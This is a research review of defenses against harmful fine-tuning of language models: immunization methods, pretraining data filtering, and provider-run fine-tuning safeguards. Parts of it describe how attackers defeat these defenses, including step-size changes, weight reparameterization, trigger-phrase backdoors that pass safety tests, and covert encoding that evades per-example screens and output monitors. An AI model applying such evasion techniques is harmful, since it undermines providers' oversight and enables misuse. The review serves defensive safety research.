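Rosati and colleagues made a narrower comparison in their work on SpecDef. They took models protected by ten earlier defenses, including RepNoise, which Rosati had helped to develop, and retrained them on material related to biological weapons. They varied only the step size. The table gives the average number of training steps over three runs before a model scored 60% on multiple-choice questions. If a model had not reached 60% after 510 steps, the table gives its final score instead. ELM and NPO-SAM are unlearning methods.

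| Defense | Smallest step size | 5 times as large | 10 times as large | 30 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | Not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO-SAM | Not reached (46%) | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | Not reached (31%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

A developer who tested only the smallest step size could have reported that TAR was never defeated. At ten times that size, it failed after about 66 steps. All ten defenses failed at one or more of the step sizes, which are all ordinary settings for fine-tuning a model.

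An attacker would choose the fastest column for each defense. The attack then takes 10 steps without a defense and 66 with TAR, the most resistant of the methods that treat a finished model. At 3 seconds a step, TAR would lengthen the attack from 30 seconds to a little over three minutes. Data filtering, which changes what the model learns in the first place, raised the number to 126 steps.

### Training for longer

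In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defenses, including Vaccine and Booster, to four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned every protected model on 9,000 harmful examples at three step sizes, for a total of 72 attacks. Each attack went through the examples three times, or 3,375 steps, and the researchers measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points during training. They did not tailor the attacks to particular defenses, so that a failure could not be blamed on an unusually clever attacker.

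All 72 models were more harmful at the end of training than at release. Because that count includes increases as small as 0.022 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, the average increase of 0.372 and the comparison with undefended models are more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the six protected models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. In most of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

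The attack sometimes improved the model's general ability. For Llama-2-7B-chat immunized with Vaccine, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the largest step size, while average accuracy on four general tests rose from 45.1% to 53.7%.

One defense, VAA, did much better on one model, keeping the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B-β at or below 0.069 throughout the attack. But the defended model's accuracy on the general tests was only 42.5% at release, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version, so the defense had already removed much of the model's value. On Qwen3-8B, VAA didn't prevent harmful answers, but the attack cut the model's accuracy from 45.5% to 25.5%, which would leave an attacker with a model of little use. Each result comes from a single run and needs to be replicated. The attack also stopped at 3,375 steps, as the researchers point out, so VAA might have failed on Zephyr after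 10,000.

The paper repeats advice that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave in 2019 about testing machine learning defenses. Testers should check whether doubling the length of an attack makes it more successful, because few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. For a similar reason, *TamperTest*, a testing framework from 2026, tracks the model throughout an attack, whereas older tests examined it only before and after. It compares models using a measure called the tamper resistance integral.

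A fair test should also include attackers who don't train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that known methods that need no training raised the attack success rate on protected models from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is an incomplete measure of protection. People who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with much less effort than fine-tuning takes.

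### How well the defenders' replies hold up

Defenders can reply that a method doesn't have to stop every attacker to be useful. Qi and colleagues agree that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that protection against accidental damage would be progress.

The best evidence for this comes from a weakened attack that Hossain and colleagues added to their tests. It ran for at most 64 steps, and only 2% of its examples were harmful, so it resembles a customer's slightly contaminated upload more than a serious attempt to corrupt a model. After tuning, Booster reduced harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness reached 0.82 or higher on every model with either defense, with or without tuning.

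Immunized models are therefore partially resistant, but a deliberate attacker could easily put in enough effort to overcome that resistance. The results for accidental damage are mixed. One released defense, CRL, lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. Another, RepNoise, failed after 100 harmless examples, though the testers had used kinds of examples that earlier research had found especially damaging. A company that fine-tunes a protected model still has to test it afterward.

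The developers of newer methods say that earlier defenses failed because they rehearsed attacks that were too short. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* makes this case for PATCHER, which did better than older methods in its developers' tests but weakened when the attack data was larger or unfamiliar. None of the outside comparisons described here includes PATCHER, so it is not yet known whether its advantage would hold up in one. TAR is a reason for caution, because in 2024 it too rehearsed longer attacks than earlier methods did.

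*A Few Steps Further* explains a difficulty that better rehearsals won't remove. The defender has to choose a defense before release, and the attacker chooses the length of the attack afterward. Longer rehearsals solve this only if the protection extends far beyond the attacks the developer rehearsed. Henderson and colleagues achieved that with BERT-tiny, but the protection has mostly fallen short in tests on larger models.

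Of the replies to these tests, the evidence least supports the one that testers assume more skill than most attackers have. In *TamperBench*, a specialized method was the most effective kind of tampering, with an average score of 0.84 across the models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so expert knowledge added very little. The changes that defeated RepNoise and TAR were also simple: reordering the examples, using standard software, and increasing the step size. An inexperienced attacker could make any of them without knowing that the model had a defense.

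The defenders have a point about persistence, as distinct from skill, because immunization may well stop a person who tries once and gives up. Some single runs against TAR failed, whereas *TamperBench* reports the best of 40 attempts and Qi and colleagues highlight the best of five.

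## The view that dangerous knowledge should be left out of the model

Nearly all the defenses in those tests start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material, and the knowledge can survive in the weights, as it did with TAR. In principle, data filtering avoids this problem. The developer removes dangerous material from the data before training begins, so the model never learns it.

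### Unlocking and teaching

Harmful fine-tuning can unlock an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. Rathi and Radford argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) that the first stage of training gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately and that later training mostly makes them usable. They write that an ability is extremely hard to remove once the model has it.

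Unlocking a model takes few examples because they only have to weaken its general tendency to refuse. Ten were enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though they didn't contain the harmful answers the model then gave. Teaching a model a subject such as chemistry takes far more, because the examples have to contain the missing facts, and learning one fact often doesn't supply the next.

The attacker therefore needs good training material as well as computing power. Finding that material takes some expertise, and so does checking whether the retrained model's answers are right. The people who most need a model's help with a weapon lack that expertise.

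Stephen Casper, who helped lead the best-known study of filtering, put the case most strongly when he said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training. That claim is too strong, because further training can supply the basis. A more defensible claim is that supplying it takes much more work than undoing a refusal.

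### A host without the receptor

Filtering could count as immunization under the definition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, which requires only that harmful training fail or take more resources than the attacker has. But it has little in common with a vaccine. Raza and colleagues deliberately expose a model to labeled falsehoods, while filtering keeps harmful material away from the model, so it has no equivalent of a dose or of immune memory.

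A host that lacks the receptor a virus needs is a closer match for a model without the dangerous knowledge. Most strains of HIV enter cells by attaching to a protein called CCR5. Some people inherit two defective copies of the gene for it, and those strains can hardly infect them, even if they have no immune memory of the virus. Their protection doesn't depend on an immune response that the virus could suppress.

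The comparison also covers one of filtering's weaknesses. Some HIV strains can infect people who lack CCR5 by using a different receptor. Dangerous information can likewise reach a filtered model by another route, such as the user's prompt.

Like the vaccine comparison, the comparison with people who lack a working CCR5 gene breaks down because the attacker controls the training. HIV can't give its host a working CCR5 gene, but someone who has downloaded a model can teach it whatever the developer left out. Filtering is therefore open to the same objection, though it does mean the attacker has to teach the model the missing knowledge.

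### Deep Ignorance

The main evidence for filtering in language models comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, some on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The filtering had up to three steps:

1. Another language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biology relevant to weapons.
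2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents in the main stage of training passed.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labeled documents, examined the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove.

The strong version of the filter skipped the third step and removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the material in the main stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak version worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

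Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers tested them with multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons. A model can often guess the answers without knowing the biology, since always choosing the longest one gets 46% right, so the team removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder format in which the model never sees the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The team found no loss of general ability on tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

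The researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects. The filtered models improved, but O'Brien (2026) says in a forum summary that they stayed well below the unfiltered model. The team estimates that filtering resisted more than ten times as much harmful training as the best defenses applied to finished models.

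Fine-tuning on harmless text gives the clearest evidence that the filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge. When the team trained the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal signals for harmful material, quickly stopped working under the same training. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own documents can't accidentally give it the missing knowledge unless the documents contain it.

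The team also tried something closer to a vaccine dose by having another model rewrite the dangerous documents with false information, then mixing the results into the final stage of training. The false documents seemed to slow relearning slightly but gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and they often raised the models' scores on a test of dangerous biology. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test.

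### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models, like the unfiltered one, did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering largely prevented the models from using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

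The paper plays down this weakness in a footnote, arguing that a model adds little by repeating information an attacker can search for. That argument is reasonable for a model that only repeats passages, but weaker for one that can compare fifty papers, identify which methods conflict and plan the work, because the attacker needs that analysis and planning as well as the papers.

The same ability is useful to a developer that keeps the weights private. The developer could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for approved scientists and withhold the database from everyone else.

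Filtering also works less well against bad behavior than against specific knowledge. Two other groups removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, and their models sometimes resisted manipulative prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that insults and a tendency to comply don't depend on precise information, while a laboratory technique may appear in only a small fraction of the training documents. If they are right, filtering could help against biological weapons but would do little to stop a model from harassing people.

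### The price of 10,000 steps

O'Brien and colleagues consider whether 10,000 steps is enough and call it "not a very large amount", because anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more for very little money.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would take about ten hours on a single H200, a specialized AI chip, and cost about $50. They describe this as the price of reversing the safeguard. But according to O'Brien's summary, the attack left the filtered models well below the unfiltered one, so full recovery might cost more than $50.

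The estimate also assumes that the attacker already has the training data, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be the real obstacle. They used an existing research dataset, whose creators reported spending more than $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests. Collecting dangerous material might be harder, although O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much data an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.

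This is a better obstacle than the extra computing that most immunization methods require of attackers, but it lasts only until someone publishes such a collection or the retrained model.

### Filtering larger models

Larger models might learn more from the text that a filter misses. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English web pages that quoted a few French phrases. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of size with models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

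One study compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to knowledge of biology, and both methods worked better on larger models. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

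The figure of 7,000 describes how inefficiently a model learns medicine from data with the medical content removed. An attacker would fine-tune the model on medical data. Against that kind of attack, token filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method, a much smaller advantage.

Rathi and Radford's work removes one worry about filtering, which is that a model has to know about a danger to refuse to help with it. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions, and the training worked better than it did on the unfiltered model.

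*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a more modest result from a separate experiment at Anthropic. Removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing and preserved the model's useful abilities.

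### Protein models

If getting the data is the main obstacle to undoing a filter, filtering should be much weaker where that data is public. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere tested such a case with protein language models, which learn from proteins' amino acid sequences instead of human text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. These models are usually open-weight, and the institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing them.

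Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. One test hid parts of a protein and measured how well the model filled them in. Another compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements.

The filter mainly affected viral proteins. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predictions and measurements for these proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. But most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses.

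The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training and recorded how much computing it took to match the unfiltered model. The table shows the results for filling in the hidden parts of one group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The costs assume $4 an hour for one H100 chip, and those for the smaller models are calculated from the study's prices and computing figures.

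| Weights in the model | Computing needed to recover | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than 0.04 exaFLOPs | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–$79 |

Recovering the ability to predict mutations was cheaper. For the largest model, it took 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs and cost roughly $16 to $23. Retraining made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins, but this loss was small compared with what they regained. In its summary, the institute calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

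The most encouraging result for filtering is that the cost of recovery rose faster than model size. The largest model has 20 times as many weights as the one with 150 million, but recovery cost at least 30 times as much. The larger models learned faster from each example, which the researchers had expected would let them recover from less data, but filtering had also put them further behind. Restoring a model 100 times larger than the largest would cost $4,700 to $7,900 if the cost rose only in proportion to size, and could cost tens of thousands of dollars if it kept rising faster. This is a rough projection from small models, and even the higher amount would not stop a company or a government.

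Some of the missing ability came back without any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Knowledge of other proteins partly carries over to viral ones, so the distinction between unlocking an ability and teaching it is less clear than the argument for filtering implies.

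Much less carried over when the task was filling in hidden parts of proteins. When the researchers left out only some viral families, performance fell mainly on those families, and the models needed data from a family to perform well on it. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the data could be a useful second safeguard. Access would be difficult to control for sequences that are already public, but new ones could be restricted from the start.

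The study has several limits. The researchers trained each model only once, used a single model design and trained for fewer steps than its original developers did. They also measured predictions about proteins, which are only a proxy for the ability to cause harm. They left out the cost of finding the data because most of it is public. That is fair for proteins, but it means the $47 to $79 figure can't be applied to a language model whose missing material is secret or scattered.

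Other work on biological models supports the same conclusion. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, among others. Black, Hanke and colleagues partly restored the missing abilities by fine-tuning the model on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025), according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by the research organization GovAI. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. GovAI concludes that filtering training data slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them.

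### Zero information and one step of training

The case for filtering assumes that a model with less information about a harmful task will take longer to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that this isn't always true. They measure this information as mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing doesn't help you predict another.

The simplest example has a single weight, *a*. The input *X* is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, the model's output is *aX*, and the attacker wants it to output *Y* = *X*. The developer releases the model with *a* = 0, so it outputs 0 for every input, and its output contains no information about *Y*.

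The loss on any example is ½(*aX* − *X*)². Because *X*² is always 1, this equals ½(*a* − 1)², and its slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore moves *a* from 0, where the model contains no information about the task, to 1, where the loss is zero and the model does the task perfectly.

The model learns this quickly because the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to learn the connection. A filtered language model may also learn some missing facts quickly, because it can still read, reason and explain ordinary biology and may need only a small adjustment to what it already knows.

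A model with zero information about a task can also be hard to train, as an example with two weights shows. Suppose the output is *abX*. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, one step of training again solves the task. With both weights at 0, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, so gradient descent never changes them. Both versions output 0 for every input, so the developer can't tell from the outputs which one is hard to train. An attacker who can edit the weights could make the second version easy to train by setting *b* to 1.

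These examples don't show how quickly a real filtered model learns, which depends on the slopes and curvature that training meets along the way.

### The retest of the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also tested the models released by O'Brien and colleagues. They changed the filtered model's weights so that it trained faster but gave the same outputs, and changed a copy of the unfiltered model so that it trained more slowly. They then fine-tuned all the versions for 293 weight updates on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology, tested them on 100 held-out questions, and averaged the accuracy over three runs.

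| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Once slowed, the unfiltered model learned the training questions more slowly than the filtered one, even though it had seen all the dangerous material. A difference in training speed is therefore poor evidence by itself that a model lacks knowledge.

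The paper goes further in one place and calls the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular form in which the developers stored the weights. The results don't fully support this. After the change, the filtered model still trailed by six points on the held-back questions, which better test whether a model has learned the subject. Three runs and 100 questions are too few to be sure whether a gap remains.

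The attack was also very different from the original one, using plain gradient descent for 293 updates on quiz questions, while O'Brien and colleagues ran up to 10,000 steps on scientific text. Part of what the models learned may have been how to take the test. The retest used the full set of questions, on which always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, almost exactly what the unchanged filtered model scored on the held-back questions. Repeating the experiment with the questions that O'Brien and colleagues screened for such shortcuts would help settle this.

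Elsewhere, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues are more careful and restrict their conclusion about these models to "these runs and budget". They say that their result limits what filtering can guarantee but does not show that filtering is useless. Filtering may still give the attacker a worse starting point or slow the training.

### O'Brien's change of view

O'Brien has since become more pessimistic about filtering. In a fall 2026 forum post that doesn't discuss the retest, O'Brien writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models because attackers can fine-tune them on the filtered-out data or put it in the prompt. O'Brien worries that *Deep Ignorance* "painted a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution.

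In the post, O'Brien also withdraws the argument that a model adds little for someone who can already find the information, saying it relied too much on the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien knows how to code, yet gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. Such agents might similarly help an attacker who has all the relevant papers, and could also do much of the work of retraining a filtered model.

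A more basic objection appeared in the replies to O'Brien's original summary. A capable model might work out the missing knowledge from ordinary physics, chemistry and biology, especially if the user describes the desired effect without naming the weapon. Preventing this would mean removing the general science or weakening the model's reasoning, and either change would make the model much less useful.

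The experiments that found filtering works better on larger models mostly measured recall and prediction, in models with at most a few billion weights. They didn't test whether a much stronger model could derive what it had never read, so the finding doesn't rule out this objection. Filtering is probably most durable for details nobody could deduce, such as the result of an unpublished experiment, and least durable for conclusions a good scientist could reach from a textbook. O'Brien now expects aggressive filtering to work "for a time" and to fail as models improve. He wants developers to look for ways to stop a model from learning or reasoning about the dangerous subject even when an attacker supplies the material.

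## The view that the developer should keep control of fine-tuning

O'Brien wants a model that can't learn about a dangerous subject even when an attacker supplies the material. A developer that keeps the weights private needs such a model less. In a fine-tuning service, the customer chooses the examples, but the developer runs the training, keeps the tuned model on its own computers, can monitor how the customer uses it and can switch it off.

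This removes most of what makes an attacker who has downloaded the model so hard to stop. The customer can't edit a weight directly, practice in private on fresh copies or keep the model after the developer withdraws it. In 2023, Qi and colleagues corrupted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat with ten examples. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is retiring, gives a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whatever their owners trained them to do. But a corrupted copy of Llama-2-7b-Chat will work for as long as somebody keeps the file.

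Stanford HAI nevertheless considers customization "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards of closed models. Keeping the weights private doesn't protect a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, because a customer's training examples change the weights even though the customer never has access to them. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo was carried out through this kind of fine-tuning service.

A service can, however, have defenses that the customer's examples don't reach. The training doesn't affect a filter on a separate computer or an employee who reads the alarms. The developer can also stop a job halfway, refuse to release the result or close the account. These defenses provide the active response that the vaccine comparison was missing, but they depend on the developer's systems and staff. The vaccinated person therefore corresponds to the whole service, not the model alone, and whether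 the comparison holds depends on how good those outside defenses are.

### What the main providers offer

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In a mid-2026 version of its guide, it offered ordinary fine-tuning for three sizes of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, and it plans to retire the smallest in October 2026. The company stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026. On July 2 it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Training ends for the remaining customers in January 2027, but their tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models.

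Anthropic offered even less, letting customers fine-tune only Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices. Claude 3 Haiku is older and smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's leading model in the comparison. Microsoft runs a separate service for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, and its 2025 documentation covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

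Withholding the newest models from fine-tuning is another safeguard, because an attacker who removes a weak model's refusals still gets only limited help from it. But it also limits how much the other defenses can achieve, since an attacker who finds the service's checks annoying, or GPT-4.1 too old, can download an open-weight model instead.

### Screening the training data

Microsoft uses a program to check uploaded training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts, according to its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*. If the program finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories. OpenAI's service rejects an upload with too many examples that break its usage policies. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reports that in early 2025 Google's service did not block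 harmful training data for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Most such screens judge each example separately. The ten innocent-looking examples that Qi and colleagues wrote were an early sign that this is not enough, and Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, turned the worry into a general argument. It rests on two conditions:

- The provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text. A moderator, for example, may need to have a threatening message translated or classified.
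- The model can word the same harmless answer in several ordinary ways.

If both hold, the choice of wording can carry a message to someone who knows what each wording stands for, while looking ordinary to everyone else. A better screen for single examples wouldn't help, because each example is harmless and the message appears only in the pattern across many of them.

The team tested this on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, with multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives. The more successful of two tuned models answered 98.4% of 61 unseen questions correctly. The researchers also built two monitors that checked each exchange with the tuned model, one for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. With both running, the model still scored 96.7%. Models from two older attacks, which used recognizable codes, fell to 16.4% and 34.4% under the same monitors.

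The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, so getting a page of written instructions from the model would take a great many requests. Davies and colleagues describe an extension to written answers but did not test it, and they don't think their attack is the most practical one. They also suspect that the answers were already in the model, which learned only a new way to express them. If so, the attack would extract less from a model trained on filtered data.

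Examining many examples together is the obvious remedy, but Davies and colleagues expect it to be difficult because uploads can be very large and an attacker can dilute the pattern with ordinary material. They did not show that it is impossible, and their argument doesn't cover a provider that keeps a record of what it has seen before.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the harm may be in the grader, a program that scores the model's answers, rather than in the examples. The customer supplies the questions and the grader, and OpenAI's system trains the model toward higher scores. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the tuned model reflects whatever priorities the grader encodes. A provider that screened only the questions would miss a grader that rewards wrong answers. OpenAI offered this kind of training only for its o4-mini model, which is also scheduled for shutdown in October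 2026.

### Safety examples and immunized models

A developer that runs the training can add safe examples to the data. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, which helped a good deal but not enough. The developer can also start from an immunized model, and immunization has worked better in this setting than in tests where the attacker holds the weights.

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen and colleagues simulated such a service, with 20% of the customer's examples harmful. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion weights on three harmless tasks: judging film reviews, sorting news stories and solving school mathematics problems. BECON gave the lowest share of harmful answers in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and was a close second to Booster in the other. The share ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% with BECON and from 14.5% to 40.8%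 with ordinary safety training. BECON also ranked first or second on the harmless task in all nine combinations.

The researchers then varied the share of harmful examples for Llama-2-7B and the mathematics task. The table shows how often an automatic moderator flagged the model's answers to harmful requests, averaged over three runs. The last column gives accuracy on the mathematics task, averaged across all the mixtures.

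| Defense | No harmful examples | 5% harmful | 15% harmful | 25% harmful | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.1% | 10.7% | 19.1% | 27.9% | 11.3% |
| Vaccine | 1.3% | 7.2% | 19.6% | 29.3% | 11.9% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 1.8% | 5.1% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Lisa | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| BECON | 1.9% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 15.6% |

Lisa is the only method in the table that works during the customer's training. It alternates between safety examples and the customer's own, so only someone who runs the training can use it. In the worst case, it protected the model nearly as well as BECON, but it made the model worse at mathematics, the skill the customer is paying for. A developer could in principle combine the two, since BECON is applied before the customer's training begins.

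These figures look much better than the 52.5% that BECON reached when an attacker with the weights made 100 passes through purely harmful data, partly because the customer here can't choose the number of passes or the step size. That is an advantage of offering fine-tuning as a service, and it takes no extra work from the developer. But the harmful examples, from BeaverTails, are openly harmful, so a decent screen should catch many of them before training begins. Immunization matters most for examples that get past the screen, and the simulation doesn't include those.

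Even 7.1% is about one harmful answer for every fourteen requests. A patient customer can keep asking, so the provider still needs to test the tuned model and watch how the customer uses it.

### Testing the tuned model

Both OpenAI and Microsoft test a tuned model before the customer can deploy it. OpenAI's test covers 13 categories, including illegal acts, self-harm instructions, hate, propaganda and violence. OpenAI sets a pass mark for each category and blocks a model that fails too often in any of them. Microsoft tests the model through simulated conversations. Its customers can't change the pass marks, and they don't pay for a training run if the resulting model fails.

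Both companies tell the customer which categories failed. An honest customer needs this information to fix the training data. An attacker can use it too, but each failed attempt gives the provider another reason to look at the account.

Safety test results can be unreliable even when nobody is trying to cheat. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, a 2025 study of 150 versions of tuned models, examined how safety measurements vary with randomness in a model's answers and minor details of the training. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a model had failed OpenAI's safety check after training on the same data and settings as one that had passed. The data consisted of questions about data analysis and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. One complaint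 doesn't show how common such errors are, but it does show that OpenAI could change its defense after a customer had finished training, which a developer can't do for a model that has been downloaded.

Deliberate evasion is harder to deal with. An attacker can train a model to give harmful answers only to requests written in a certain code or containing a certain phrase. The model then refuses every harmful request in a standard test. A tester has to find out how the attacker means to use the model, and the best clue is the training data.

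Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used a language model with software tools to check fine-tuning jobs for attacks. Their auditor can read the training examples, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues' tests. It can also adapt those requests, for instance by putting them into a code it has worked out from the training data. It then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the more capable Claude Opus 4 had safeguards that made it refuse to handle coded text and weapons topics.

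They tested the auditor on eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, auditing each model 20 times. All eight attacks had gone through OpenAI's service and evaded its defenses. The table shows how often the auditor caught these attacks with different tools, depending on how many false alarms the provider will accept.

| Tools available to the auditor | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
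|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data, questions to both models, standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions to both models, adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of all the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

With the other tools unchanged, adapting the test to the training data raises detection from 1.9% to 45.3% of the attacks when the auditor may not raise any false alarms. The paper's headline figure, the 56.2% in the last row, depends on allowing one false alarm. Each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false alarm rate means a single alarm, and forbidding it cuts detection to 6.2%. The five harmless models also can't represent everything customers might upload. A provider might reasonably prefer the tools in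 the fourth row, which catch slightly fewer attacks at a 1% false alarm rate but far more when no false alarms are allowed.

False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider runs 100,000 jobs and one in a thousand is malicious. At the headline rates, the auditor would catch 56 of the 100 malicious jobs and raise 999 false alarms, about 18 for every malicious job caught. The provider couldn't ban everyone the auditor flags, but a large company could have staff review the thousand or so cases.

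Egler and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to fine-tuning that was meant to be harmless but weakened the model's safeguards. The customer in such a case is not an attacker, but the alarm still points to a real weakness in the model, which the customer would probably want to know about.

### Filters on answers and records of accounts

Once a tuned model is in use, the provider can still check each request and answer. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *Jailbreak-Tuning* that fine-tuning could remove the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the earlier *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped the attacks they used, though not more sophisticated ones. That is a criticism of the companies, but it also supports keeping the weights private, because nobody can impose a filter on a model running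 on an attacker's own computer.

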